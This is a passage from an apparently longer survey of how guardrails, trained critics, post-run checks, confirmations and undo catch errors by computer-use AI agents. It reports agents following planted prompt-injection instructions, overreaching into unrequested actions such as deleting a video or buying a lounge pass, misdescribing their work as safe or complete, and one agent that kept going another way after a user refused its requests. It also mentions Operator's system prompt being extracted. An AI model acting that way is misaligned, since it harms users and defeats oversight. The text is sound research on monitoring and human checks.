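| DeAction | GPT-5.1 Instant | 73.4% | 86.4% | 25% |
| Task Shield | GPT-5.1 Instant | 51.4% | 88.8% | 66% |
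| InferAct | GPT-5.1 Instant | 51.4% | 87.3% | 65% |

A guardrail that flagged every action on this benchmark would have 44% precision and 100% recall. A precision of 51% is therefore only slightly better than flagging everything, and high recall can be misleading. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, InferAct caught 96% of the misaligned actions but also flagged about 81% of the aligned ones.

Most of DeAction's advantage seems to come from its slower, systematic analysis. On a sample of 566 actions, precision was 70.6% with the fast check alone and 85.4% with both stages. A smaller model could do the fast check and write the summaries without loss of accuracy, which cut the estimated cost from about 1.1 to 0.4 US cents per step. When the smaller model also did the systematic analysis, recall fell from 75.1% to 65.7%.

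### Errors without an attacker

The overall figures combine attacks with the agent's own mistakes, and DeAction is better at detecting attacks. It caught 90% of the actions that followed planted instructions, 74% of the harmful actions without an attacker and 68% of the irrelevant ones. These rates imply an overall recall of about 81%, so they probably come from a different configuration than the 76.8% in the table. Attacks are probably easier to detect because a planted instruction is visible on the screen, whereas an agent's own mistake often looks like ordinary work.

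DeAction was also poor at identifying the kind of error. Only 41% of the misaligned actions that it labelled as harmful mistakes actually were harmful mistakes. A developer who wanted to block harmful mistakes but allow merely irrelevant actions could not rely on these labels.

The researchers inserted most of the benchmark's 210 harmful actions themselves. In the runs they had collected, they found only 158 mistakes that the agents had made on their own, and about a sixth of those, or roughly 26, were harmful. For each inserted action, a language model chose one of 13 templates, such as "delete file" or "change network settings", and adapted it to a recorded task. An agent then carried out the unwanted action, and the researchers spliced it into the original run and replayed the whole sequence.

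In one example, the user wants to extract the subtitles from a video. The agent saves them correctly, checks the file, and then deletes the video as if tidying up.

Inserted errors could be unrealistically easy to spot. DeAction caught 72.5% of the agents' own errors in the constructed runs and 66.5% in the collected ones, so the effect seems modest. The choice of templates is a bigger concern, because all 13 describe a separate unwanted task and none covers a wrong recipient, date or amount within the right task. A payment to Robin instead of Robert is harder to notice than a deleted video when the request was about subtitles, so DeAction may well catch fewer errors of that kind.

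### When wrong actions are rare

As with Althoubi's command checker, precision depends on how many actions are wrong in the first place. If *p* is the share of wrong actions, *r* the recall and *f* the share of correct actions that the guardrail flags, then

precision = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

At DeAction's most precise setting, *r* is 76.8% and *f* is about 6.8%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 hypothetical actions.

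| Share of actions that are wrong | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44%, as in MisActBench | 339 | 38 | 102 | 90% |
| 10% | 77 | 61 | 23 | 56% |
| 2% | 15 | 67 | 5 | 19% |
| 0.5% | 4 | 68 | 1 | 5% |

If 2% of actions were wrong, fewer than one in five of the guardrail's alarms would be right. For half of its alarms to be right, the guardrail would have to flag at most about 1.6% of correct actions.

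Real tasks contain many obvious steps, such as opening the email program to send an email, so the false-alarm rate might be lower in practice, but one live result suggests that it is still considerable. When three agents worked on ordinary OSWorld desktop tasks with no attacker, DeAction flagged 15.9% of their steps. This version used GPT-5.1 Instant, which raises more false alarms. Nobody labelled the flagged steps, so the share of correct alarms is unknown. If 2% of the steps were misaligned, at most about one alarm in eight could have been correct.

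The alarms did little damage to the agents' success on these tasks:

| Agent | Tasks completed without DeAction | With DeAction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 26.0% | 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0% | 39.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse with DeAction than without it. These differences are hard to interpret because the researchers took the figures for agents without DeAction from a public leaderboard rather than rerunning the agents. Task Shield and InferAct, which flag more actions, lowered OpenCUA's result to about 36.5%.

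A false alarm probably does little harm here because DeAction has the agent revise the action instead of ending the task. False alarms would be more of a problem if each one interrupted the user. Across all the live tests, including those with attackers, 78% of flagged actions led to a revision that the guardrail accepted. The checks took 7.2 seconds of an average 28.1-second step.

### Models trained to criticise clicks

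DeAction prompts general-purpose models. Other researchers train a *critic*, usually a small model that specialises in judging actions on a screen. Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an early one, GUI-Critic-R1, and described it in *Look Before You Leap: A GUI-Critic-R1 Model*. Althoubi's paper has the same main title but is unrelated.

Before a phone agent acts, GUI-Critic-R1 describes the screen, predicts what the action will do and gives a verdict. If the verdict is "incorrect", it suggests a better action. In one example, the user wants to rename an audio file and the agent is about to press "Delete". The critic recommends pressing "Rename" instead.

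Training such a model requires wrong actions, but public recordings of phone use contain mostly correct ones. The researchers therefore had a small model propose its own action for each recorded screen and kept the proposals that fixed rules judged incorrect. GPT-4o filtered out doubtful labels. The critic first learned to imitate about 11,000 examples, then improved through reinforcement learning, in which it received a score for each answer:

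score = 0.8 × correct verdict + 0.1 × correct suggestion + 0.1 × correct format

Accuracy on familiar types of phone app fell from 69.2% to 50.5% when the wrong actions were random substitutions rather than a model's own mistakes.

Even the full version of the critic was far from reliable, with an accuracy of 58.8% on unfamiliar phone apps and 63.1% on websites. GPT-4o scored higher on both without special training (62.3% and 68.5%). When the critic advised a live phone agent, the agent's success rate on 116 tasks rose from 22.4% to 27.6%, or six more tasks. GPT-4o in the same role did not change the success rate.

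Later critics use more data. *OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used a program to alter correct actions from phones, websites and desktops. For instance, the program inserted typing before the click that selects a text field, or moved a click to another control. This produced about 150,000 wrong actions to accompany 160,000 correct ones. The resulting critic raised one agent's success on OSWorld from 29.2% to 31.0%. *GAIA* (2026) argues that artificial errors like these are flawed because they don't resemble real agents' mistakes. The poor result with random substitutions in the GUI-Critic-R1 study supports that argument.

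An agent's description of its own action can also mislead a critic. Agents often describe a click in words, such as "double-click the SpecialProjects folder", and supply the coordinates separately. If the description is sensible, the critic may approve a click that will miss its target. Critics also have difficulty telling what the coordinates point to. In one of DeAction's false alarms, the agent correctly clicked the "Slide" menu in a presentation program, but DeAction predicted that the click would open the "Window" menu.

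*A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents HiViG, which draws a red cross on the screenshot where the click would land and keeps a running summary of what the agent has achieved. The agent's description was hidden in 30% of the training examples so that the critic had to learn to look at the screen. With Gemini 3 Flash as the agent, average success across web, phone and Windows tasks rose from 41.4% without a critic to 50.4% with HiViG. It fell to 36.1% with GUI-Critic-R1, so a poor critic can make an agent less successful.

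The running summary accounted for most of the improvement. On the web tasks, the agent's results were:

| Help given to the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
| Error check only | 35.1% |
| Running summary only | 42.9% |
| Both | 45.5% |

With the summary in place, checking for errors added only 2.6 percentage points. With another agent, the full system roughly doubled the time per step, from 8.2 to 17.4 seconds. None of these live tests counted silent errors, and an agent can complete more tasks simply because it gets stuck less often.

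*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) examines 63 steps on which a critic disagreed with human labels. In 26 of them, the critic didn't know the application well enough and mistook a wrong route for the intended one. For example, it expected the agent to use the password manager for a task that required the cookie settings. In 14 cases, it misread the screen or the effect of a click. In another 12, it did not enforce a requirement stated in the request, such as a number, a folder or a time range, so a critic can miss the error when an agent ignores a limit such as "before 7 PM".

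A critic that runs after the action can compare the screenshots from before and after it, so it doesn't have to predict the result. *VisCritic* (2026) does this and has a separate label for actions that hit the wrong target. The advantage over prediction may be small. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), a critic given only the earlier screenshot agreed with human experts on 88.7% of 200 sampled steps, and one given both screenshots agreed on 90.6%, though the two critics answered slightly different questions. A critic that needs the later screenshot would also catch a mistaken "Send" only after the message had gone out.

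### Investigating after the run

A screenshot can show that the agent typed a command to change a file's permissions, but not whether the change took effect. *SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets a second model inspect the computer after the agent has finished.

In SCOUT's first stage, a model reads the request, the initial screenshot and the list of actions, and writes down what the agent should have achieved and what might have gone wrong. It does not see the agent's reasoning, because an agent may wrongly describe its work as safe or complete, and such claims misled Advani's judges. In the second stage, a model follows these notes, with tools that let it open files, read settings, click through programs and retrieve earlier screenshots.

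The researchers scored the verdicts with F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On tasks with harmless instructions that can lead to unsafe behaviour, SCOUT scored 75.4 out of 100 at detecting unsafe runs. The best method that used only screenshots scored 69.1, and methods with tools but no list of things to look for scored 29.4 to 41.7. In one run, an agent uploaded a personal receipt to an outside website to convert it to a PDF. A tool-using model without the list missed the privacy risk, although it could have examined the receipt.

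The comparison between SCOUT and the screenshot method is uncertain because the two judged different runs. But removing SCOUT's first stage reduced its score to 53.1, which suggests that access to the evidence is not enough without some indication of what to look for.

Feedback from SCOUT also reduced the share of unsafe runs from 30.2% to 17.2%. But the researchers reset the computer to its original state before each new attempt, which a user can't do once an agent has sent an email.

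Finding the exact mistake in a long run is harder than noticing that something went wrong. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested both on records of agents that used functions rather than a screen, with no attacker involved. The runs averaged 24 steps, and most of the errors were again inserted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average F1 of 80.3 at separating safe runs from risky ones, but only 36.1 at finding the risky step and naming the type of error, even though it got credit for any answer within three steps of the right one. A warning this accurate could prompt someone to review the run, but it often wouldn't show which action to undo.

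### Can any check verify intent?

Better models may improve all these results. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that even so, no check could ever verify what a user intended. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A check on a proposed action can answer two questions. Does the action obey the rules, such as a spending limit? And does it do what the user wanted?
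2. The first question has a definite answer, which someone can confirm afterwards by looking at what the agent spent.
3. The second question has no formal definition of "what the user wanted" to test the action against.
4. Nobody can confirm the answer afterwards either, because the user's state of mind is unobservable. Feedback is a poor substitute, since people may tolerate a result they didn't ask for or judge it by how things turned out.
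5. A check of intent can therefore give only a probability, and it is misleading to call the result "verified".

They also discuss a related argument from a 2025 review by Shi and colleagues, which uses Rice's theorem, proved in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Shi and colleagues infer that no procedure can verify an agent's behaviour across all inputs.

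Bhatia and Neuman say explicitly that their claim does not depend on Rice's theorem. The theorem applies to well-defined properties, and they deny that intent is well defined. The theorem would be a weak objection to guardrails anyway. It rules out a method that works for every possible program, but a guardrail checks one action in one situation. A program can still check, for example, whether the payee field contains "Robert".

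The fourth premise is the most debatable. It is convincing when users haven't decided what they want, as with the participants who had not thought about which aquarium price to use. It is much less convincing when the question is whom to pay. A user who meant Robert can say so afterwards, and for practical purposes that establishes what the user intended. People can recognise a payment to the wrong person without a formal definition.

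The agreement of 0.84 among the MisActBench annotators supports the same conclusion, since with the same information they usually reached the same verdict about an action. But they could all be wrong about what the user intended. If there are two contacts called Robert, three annotators might agree on the wrong one. In addition, more than half of the misaligned actions in the benchmark followed planted instructions, which are relatively easy to recognise.

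People agree less on other material. In the what-if study, two coders initially disagreed about the meaning of 44% of the questions. The HINTBench annotators had a kappa of only 0.54, although they had the different task of deciding whether to accept whole constructed runs.

A check of intent seems to yield an estimate, though some estimates can come close to certainty. Bhatia and Neuman want systems to report these estimates separately from the rule checks, and to require more confidence before actions that are harder to reverse. They acknowledge that the cut-off is difficult to choose. Developers would normally adjust it by comparing estimates with outcomes, but user feedback partly measures what people will put up with.

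### What an imperfect estimate is worth

An estimate can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. In the example where 2% of actions are wrong, an alarm raises the probability of an error to 19%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 0.5%.

Whether to stop then depends on the stakes. Suppose stopping a wrong action always prevents its harm, and stopping a correct one always does the same amount of harm. After an alarm, there are about 67 correct actions for every 15 wrong ones, so stopping is worthwhile if a wrong action would do more than about 4.4 times as much harm as a needless stop. Without an alarm, the threshold is about 200 times. By this calculation, a further check may be worthwhile for a large payment even when the guardrail finds nothing wrong, but may not be for a page number even after an alarm.

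Stopping a task can still harm the user, though. Bhatia and Neuman describe an assistant that pays a deposit on a rental apartment and then passes the application to the letting agency's own agent, which demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor correctly halts the process, and the user loses the deposit. A person might have negotiated or decided to hand over the documents. Doubts about a task like this should be raised before the deposit is paid, when the user has little to lose by stopping.

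### Rewording a request without changing its meaning

In a test, unlike in everyday use, researchers can decide in advance what the user intends. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this in *INTENTEST*, a method they later renamed TAI3, to examine whether agents still do the right thing when a request is worded differently. It tests agents that call functions, mainly without a graphical interface.

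TAI3 starts from the definition of a function and divides the possible values of each parameter into three groups. *Valid* values should lead to a correct call, *invalid* ones to a refusal or warning, and *underspecified* ones to a question. Each group has subdivisions, such as different ways of writing a date. The method then works through four steps:

1. A language model writes a simple request for each subdivision.
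2. It rewrites the request in ways that should be harder for an agent but keep the same meaning. It might have the user hesitate between two options, for instance, or spread an amount over two sentences so that the agent has to add.
3. A model discards rewordings that change the meaning. A smaller model ranks the rest by how difficult it would be to recover the original intent from them.
4. The agent receives the most difficult requests, and TAI3 checks its function calls against the intended behaviour.

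The researchers give three examples from a smart lock, all with an agent running on GPT-4o mini. When asked to let Tom in for an hour the next morning, the agent entered 29 February 2022, which doesn't exist. When asked for weekly access, which the lock does not support, it granted permanent access. When a user asked for access "tomorrow" without giving a time, it gave the guest access for the whole day. The lock's software could reject the impossible date, but permanent access and a full day are both valid settings, so those two errors would be silent.

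TAI3 tested GPT-4o mini on 80 functions in areas such as finance, health care and office work. Depending on the area, the tests found at least one error in 55–72% of the subdivisions with valid values and 57–74% of those with underspecified values. These percentages aren't error rates per request, because the agent got up to five deliberately difficult requests per subdivision and one failure was enough for the subdivision to count. If each request had an independent 17% chance of causing an error, five requests would produce at least one error about 60% of the time. The models tested are also old by now.

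The method is more useful for finding weak points before release than for predicting how often users will encounter them. Ordinary test sets can miss many kinds of input. One existing benchmark had four test cases for a function that transfers money, which covered two of the six kinds of valid input that TAI3 distinguishes and none of the six kinds of invalid input.

TAI3 still relies on a language model to judge whether a rewording has kept the original intent. Feng and colleagues argue that comparing a request with a known intent is easier than working out the intent from scratch. That is plausible, but when the model gets this comparison wrong, TAI3 can count an agent's correct response to a changed request as an error.

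## Do previews, confirmations and clarifying questions catch errors in time?

The user knows whom they meant to pay, while a guardrail has to estimate it. An agent can use that knowledge by previewing an action and waiting for approval, or by asking a question when a request is unclear. Either can stop an error before it does harm, but only if the agent asks at the right moment and the user notices what is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) found that people refused more unsafe actions when the approval prompt gave the exact details, but still approved 43% of them.

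### Two-stage commit

Van Dam recommends a *two-stage commit* for control rooms, where one command can affect many things at once. In the first stage, the system says how it understood the request and how it intends to fulfil it, and highlights the intended change on the screen. In the second, it makes the change, but only after the user has explicitly approved. For the bank transfer, this could work as follows:

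1. The user says "Transfer 40 to Robert", and the assistant understands "Robin".
2. The app fills in the transfer form but sends nothing to the bank.
3. The assistant highlights the payee and the amount, and asks "Send 40 euros to Robin?"
4. The user says "No, to Robert". The assistant changes the payee and asks again, with the new name.
5. The user says yes, and the app sends the order.

The assistant has to ask again in step 4 because the correction could also go wrong, for example by starting a second transfer.

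If the assistant had asked only "Proceed?" in step 3, the user would have had to look at the form to find the wrong payee. "Send 40 euros to Robin?" includes the wrong name, so the user can compare it with the one they have in mind. This difference matters most to someone who is listening to the assistant without watching the screen.

The specific question exposes the error only if the app takes the name from the form it is about to submit. If the model writes the question from its memory of the request, the question may read "Send 40 euros to Robert?" while the form contains Robin, and the user would approve the wrong payment. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) observed eight people using three existing agents and found that the most frequent agent error was this kind of mismatch, between the action in the log and the action on the screen. In a travel-planning task,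 the log recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

Van Dam proposes the two-stage commit but does not test it with users. The paper's tests measure how accurately models turn requests into function calls.

### What the prompt has to show

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues is the closest available comparison between asking "Proceed?" and asking a more specific question. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor.

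Eighty volunteers each reviewed 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
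| The same details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts as in the row above, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With the exact details, approvals of unsafe actions fell by 11.7 percentage points and approvals of legitimate ones by only 1.7, so the details seem to have helped people tell the two apart rather than just refuse more often. The drop in unsafe approvals could still be due to chance. If all the decisions were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to 24 points, and the true interval is probably wider because each person made several decisions.

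A prompt can be specific and accurate but still leave out information people need. "Send report.csv to the auditor?", for example, doesn't show what is in the file. The fourth prompt added a sentence explaining that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. People approved fewer unsafe actions with this prompt than with the full log, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 points is also uncertain, with an interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

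A payment to Robin instead of Robert is most like the cases in which the proposed action itself reveals the problem, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. Even then, people approved 10 of 40 unsafe actions with the full log and 7 of 40 with the consequence statement. They were checking against instructions in a made-up scenario, and someone who had just said "Robert" would probably find "Robin" easier to spot. But half the actions in the experiment were unsafe, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than users normally have.

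### Which actions need approval

An agent that asked before every click would be useless, so it needs a way to recognise which actions are important enough to ask about. In *From Interaction to Impact* (2025), Zhang, Schoop and colleagues worked with 12 experts to develop a taxonomy of the effects of actions in phone apps, with ten categories. The table applies six of these categories to the mistaken transfer, and its right-hand column is illustrative.

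| Category | What it asks | The transfer to Robin |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Can the user undo the action, and for how long? | Easily before sending, perhaps not afterwards |
| Effects of undoing | Does anything remain after the user undoes it? | Robin may already have received a notification |
| Impact on the user | Does it change the user's money, data or habits? | The user loses 40 euros |
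| Impact on others | Does it affect other people? | Robin receives money and Robert does not |
| Repetition | What happens if the agent does it twice? | Robin may receive 80 euros |
| Verification | Can the user see in the app whether it worked? | Yes, in the list of payments |

The other four are the user's purpose, the change to the interface, dependence on outside conditions, and how long the effects last.

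Some actions can be undone only for a while. A messaging app may let users retract a message for two minutes, and an order may be easy to cancel until it ships. Checking whether an action worked is particularly relevant to silent errors. If a command to turn off a garden watering system fails, the owner may learn of it only from the water bill.

Zhang and colleagues also had people sort recorded phone actions into three levels: the agent may act alone, the agent should ask first, or the user should take over. In existing collections of phone recordings, mostly of browsing and searching, people judged that the agent could act alone in all but 2–8% of the tasks. An agent that asked only when people thought it necessary would rarely interrupt tasks like these.

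The models were poor at predicting the level. On 209 recordings made to include more consequential actions, the best result was 58.4%, from a version of GPT-4 given screenshots, the taxonomy and worked examples. Always choosing the middle level would have scored 49.3%. The same model scored only 25.8% without the taxonomy, but the taxonomy didn't help Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Models also had trouble judging reversibility, scoring between 47% and 67%. But the first two human annotators agreed on it only 55.5% of the time, so the category itself is part of the difficulty. The models often overestimated an action's impact. One treated clearing the history of an empty calculator as something the user should do personally. That mistake only interrupts the user unnecessarily, whereas underestimating the impact of a payment would let it go through unchecked.

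This result was published in March 2025 and used models that are now long out of date. Newer models probably do better. For the most consequential buttons, such as "Send" in a banking app, a developer could avoid the problem by requiring approval regardless of the model's assessment.

### When to check during a long task

Approval just before the last step can come too late to save the user's time, because the agent may have built on an early mistake for several minutes. Zhou and colleagues developed a method for choosing earlier checkpoints. They observed that people usually handle an agent's mistakes in four stages: they confirm whether the result is right, find the first wrong step, correct it, and wait for the agent to redo the rest. For each possible checkpoint, the method calculates

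expected time = time to check + (chance of no error × expected time for the remaining steps) + the expected cost of an error

To get the last term, the method multiplies the chance of an error at each step where the first error could occur by the time needed to find and correct it, redo the work and finish the task. It then adds up the results. The method works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints with the lowest total.

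How often to check depends heavily on the agent's reliability. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will make at least one error in about 40% of ten-step tasks. At 99%, it will do so in about 10% of them, and a single check at the end may be enough.

In a test with 48 people and simulated agents that made planned errors, checkpoints during the task cut the time per task by 13.5% compared with one check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. The study did not measure how many silent errors users caught. The method for placing checkpoints assumes that users recognise an error whenever they check, but in earlier observations participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. Because the method considers only time, it would not by itself put a check before an irreversible payment.

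### What Operator confirmed

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety document for the company's browser agent, lists "model mistakes" as one of three areas of risk. According to the newsletter thezvi, the card reports errors on 13% of standard tasks before confirmations were added, including serious errors, such as sending an email to the wrong person, on 5%. Confirmations reportedly reduced these rates by 90%.

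A 90% reduction would mean about 5 serious errors in 1,000 tasks instead of 50. That is much better than the result in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where people refused at most 76% of the unsafe actions. The two settings differ, but achieving this in everyday use would require the agent to ask before nearly every serious mistake and the user to notice nearly all of them.

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes three safeguards. The agent should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email. It should decline some sensitive tasks, including banking transactions. On sensitive sites, such as email, the user has to supervise it closely in a "watch mode".

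*ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes more detailed instructions that the researcher Johann Rehberger obtained from the agent. They told it to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, including purchases, deletions, appointments and messages, but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a cart. This avoids many needless confirmation requests, since a user can easily empty a cart. But the final request then has to reveal every mistake the agent made along the way. If the agent has added a child to a hotel booking instead of an adult, the user can spot the mistake in "Book for one adult and one child?" but not in "Complete the booking?"

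In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model, o3, and kept the same general approach (OpenAI, 2025). The safety document for that version repeats the aim that Operator should ask before making purchases or sending emails, and should refuse banking transactions. An agent that followed these rules would not have paid Robin by mistake, because it would have refused to make the payment to Robert at all.

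### Asking instead of guessing

A confirmation presents only one interpretation of the request, so it can hide an ambiguity that a clarifying question would reveal. If the user has two contacts called Robert, "Send 40 euros to Robert?" sounds right whichever one the agent has chosen. The agent has to ask "Robert Jansen or Robert Smit?", which it can do only if it notices that the name is ambiguous.

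Agents notice that they are stuck more readily than they notice that an instruction is ambiguous. Operator, for example, asked a user what to do when a restaurant had no table at 7:00, only at 6:15 or 7:45. Zhou and colleagues tried nine agent systems and found that most ran whole tasks without asking the user anything. Those that did pause usually lacked something they needed to continue, such as a password. If a user asks an agent to pay Robert and has two contacts with that name, the agent doesn't get stuck, because the payment works with either one.

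In earlier tests, the desktop agents studied by Shayegani and colleagues often acted on ambiguous requests, and the voice-controlled network program asked about only half of the commands it could not carry out. These results do not show how well current agents recognise ambiguity. Neither do Van Dam's model tests, because their prompt told the models never to ask for clarification.

Asking also has a cost, which the agent can weigh against the cost of a wrong guess. A question is worthwhile if

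chance of a wrong guess × cost of the mistake > cost of asking

Suppose the agent is 90% sure which Robert the user wants to pay, and recovering a wrong payment would take half an hour. The expected loss from guessing is 3 minutes, so a 10-second question is worth asking. If the agent is 90% sure that a page number belongs in the centre, and moving it would take 20 seconds, the expected loss is 2 seconds and the agent should go ahead without asking.

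To decide whether a question is worth asking, the agent has to know how likely it is to be wrong, which is the hard part. It also matters when the agent asks. The user can easily answer while they are still there, but if the question comes ten minutes later, the agent may have to wait until they return.

Morae, a system cited by Zhou and colleagues, looks for ambiguous choices during a task and asks the user to decide. This could have helped in the first Magentic-UI study, where the agent picked a price for aquarium passes without asking.

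### Do people read the prompts?

People who see many prompts may stop reading them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Let the Agent Do It?* among users of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests.

Only 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained, "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described approving code without reading it because it was due in three hours.

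In the survey, however, 76.6% of respondents said they take more care when an agent wants to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do when a request is unexpected. Users might not take that extra care with a payment to the wrong person, because they have just asked for a payment and expect a prompt about it.

These are self-reports, and people may well overstate how carefully they read. Salerno and colleagues also cite usage data showing that people approve 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because an attentive user would also approve 93% of the proposed actions if 93% were fine. To measure inattention, researchers would need to know how many of the approved actions were wrong.

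Refusing an agent's request may not prevent an error either. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. If a user answers only "no" to a proposed payment, the agent can't tell whether the payee, the amount or the whole idea was wrong. A reply such as "No, to Robert" identifies the payee as the mistake and supplies the right one.

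Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's ironies of automation to AI agents. They recommend adding friction at important points so that the user has to think before continuing. For instance, a banking app could make the user pick the payee from two names instead of pressing "yes". They also suggest that organisations rotate the people who supervise agents and train them to recognise fatigue. Their position paper draws on earlier research and does not test these measures on agents.

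### Fewer prompts

Another reply to the objection is to ask users less often and reserve prompts for risky actions. Coding agents already allow this. Claude Code has a mode, introduced partly to reduce approval fatigue, in which a model reviews actions automatically. Codex lets users approve an action once or for a whole session.

A controlled comparison gives little support for the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

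One group had to approve every action. The second had to approve only the actions that a model had selected in advance. Participants in the third set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| | Approve everything | Model chooses | User sets rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
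| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The model's prompts were well targeted. It let eight necessary actions through and prompted users about ten others, including all seven cases of overreach. These users spent about 12 seconds per prompt, compared with 8 seconds for people who were asked to approve every action. But they blocked no more of the overreach, and possibly slightly less.

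Setting rules in advance worked worst. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they then approved two thirds of the overreach they saw. They may have relaxed because they had set the rules themselves, but they did not report feeling more in control than the other groups. Yan assigned some late recruits only to this group, so assignment was not fully random.

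These results don't settle the question. The session took about 11 minutes, too short for the fatigue that builds up over weeks, and fewer prompts might help more in the long run. Some approvals were probably also sincere. In the group that approved everything, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which was outside the task but, unlike a payment to Robin, may have seemed useful.

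A program could also handle the clear cases and leave only the doubtful ones to the user. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that keeps its own record of what the agent has done and compares each proposed action with the user's instructions. When the monitor automatically blocked both violations and uncertain cases, the number of unsafe actions one small model completed in 120 attacked runs fell from 52 to 6. The number of legitimate tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. The researchers suggest sending the uncertain cases to the user instead, but they did not test this.

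### Undo

If people will miss some errors whatever the prompt says, it helps to make the errors reversible. For example, an agent could save a draft instead of sending a message, or move files to the recycle bin instead of deleting them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes rollback among the controls it surveys, and notes that the way an agent acts on software affects how easily someone can reverse the consequences. Salerno and colleagues want permission prompts to show whether and how the user can undo an action, with stronger warnings if the user can't. Neither paper tests undo, and one of the few tests, TaskVM's, had only six trials.

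When most actions are right, undo requires fewer responses from the user than confirmation does. If an agent makes 100 payments and two are wrong, a user who confirms each one answers 98 unnecessary questions. A bank could instead hold each payment for an hour and send a message such as "40 euros will go to Robin at 15:00", and the user would need to respond only to cancel the two wrong payments.

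But undo only helps if the user notices the error before the time for undoing it runs out. Two minutes is enough to retract a message if the user is looking at the screen, but not if they learn of the mistake from Robert the next day. Backups last longer, and William Baude used one to recover lecture notes that an agent had deleted. A user can also leave a message about a delayed payment unread, just as they can a confirmation, and the money then goes to Robin an hour later.
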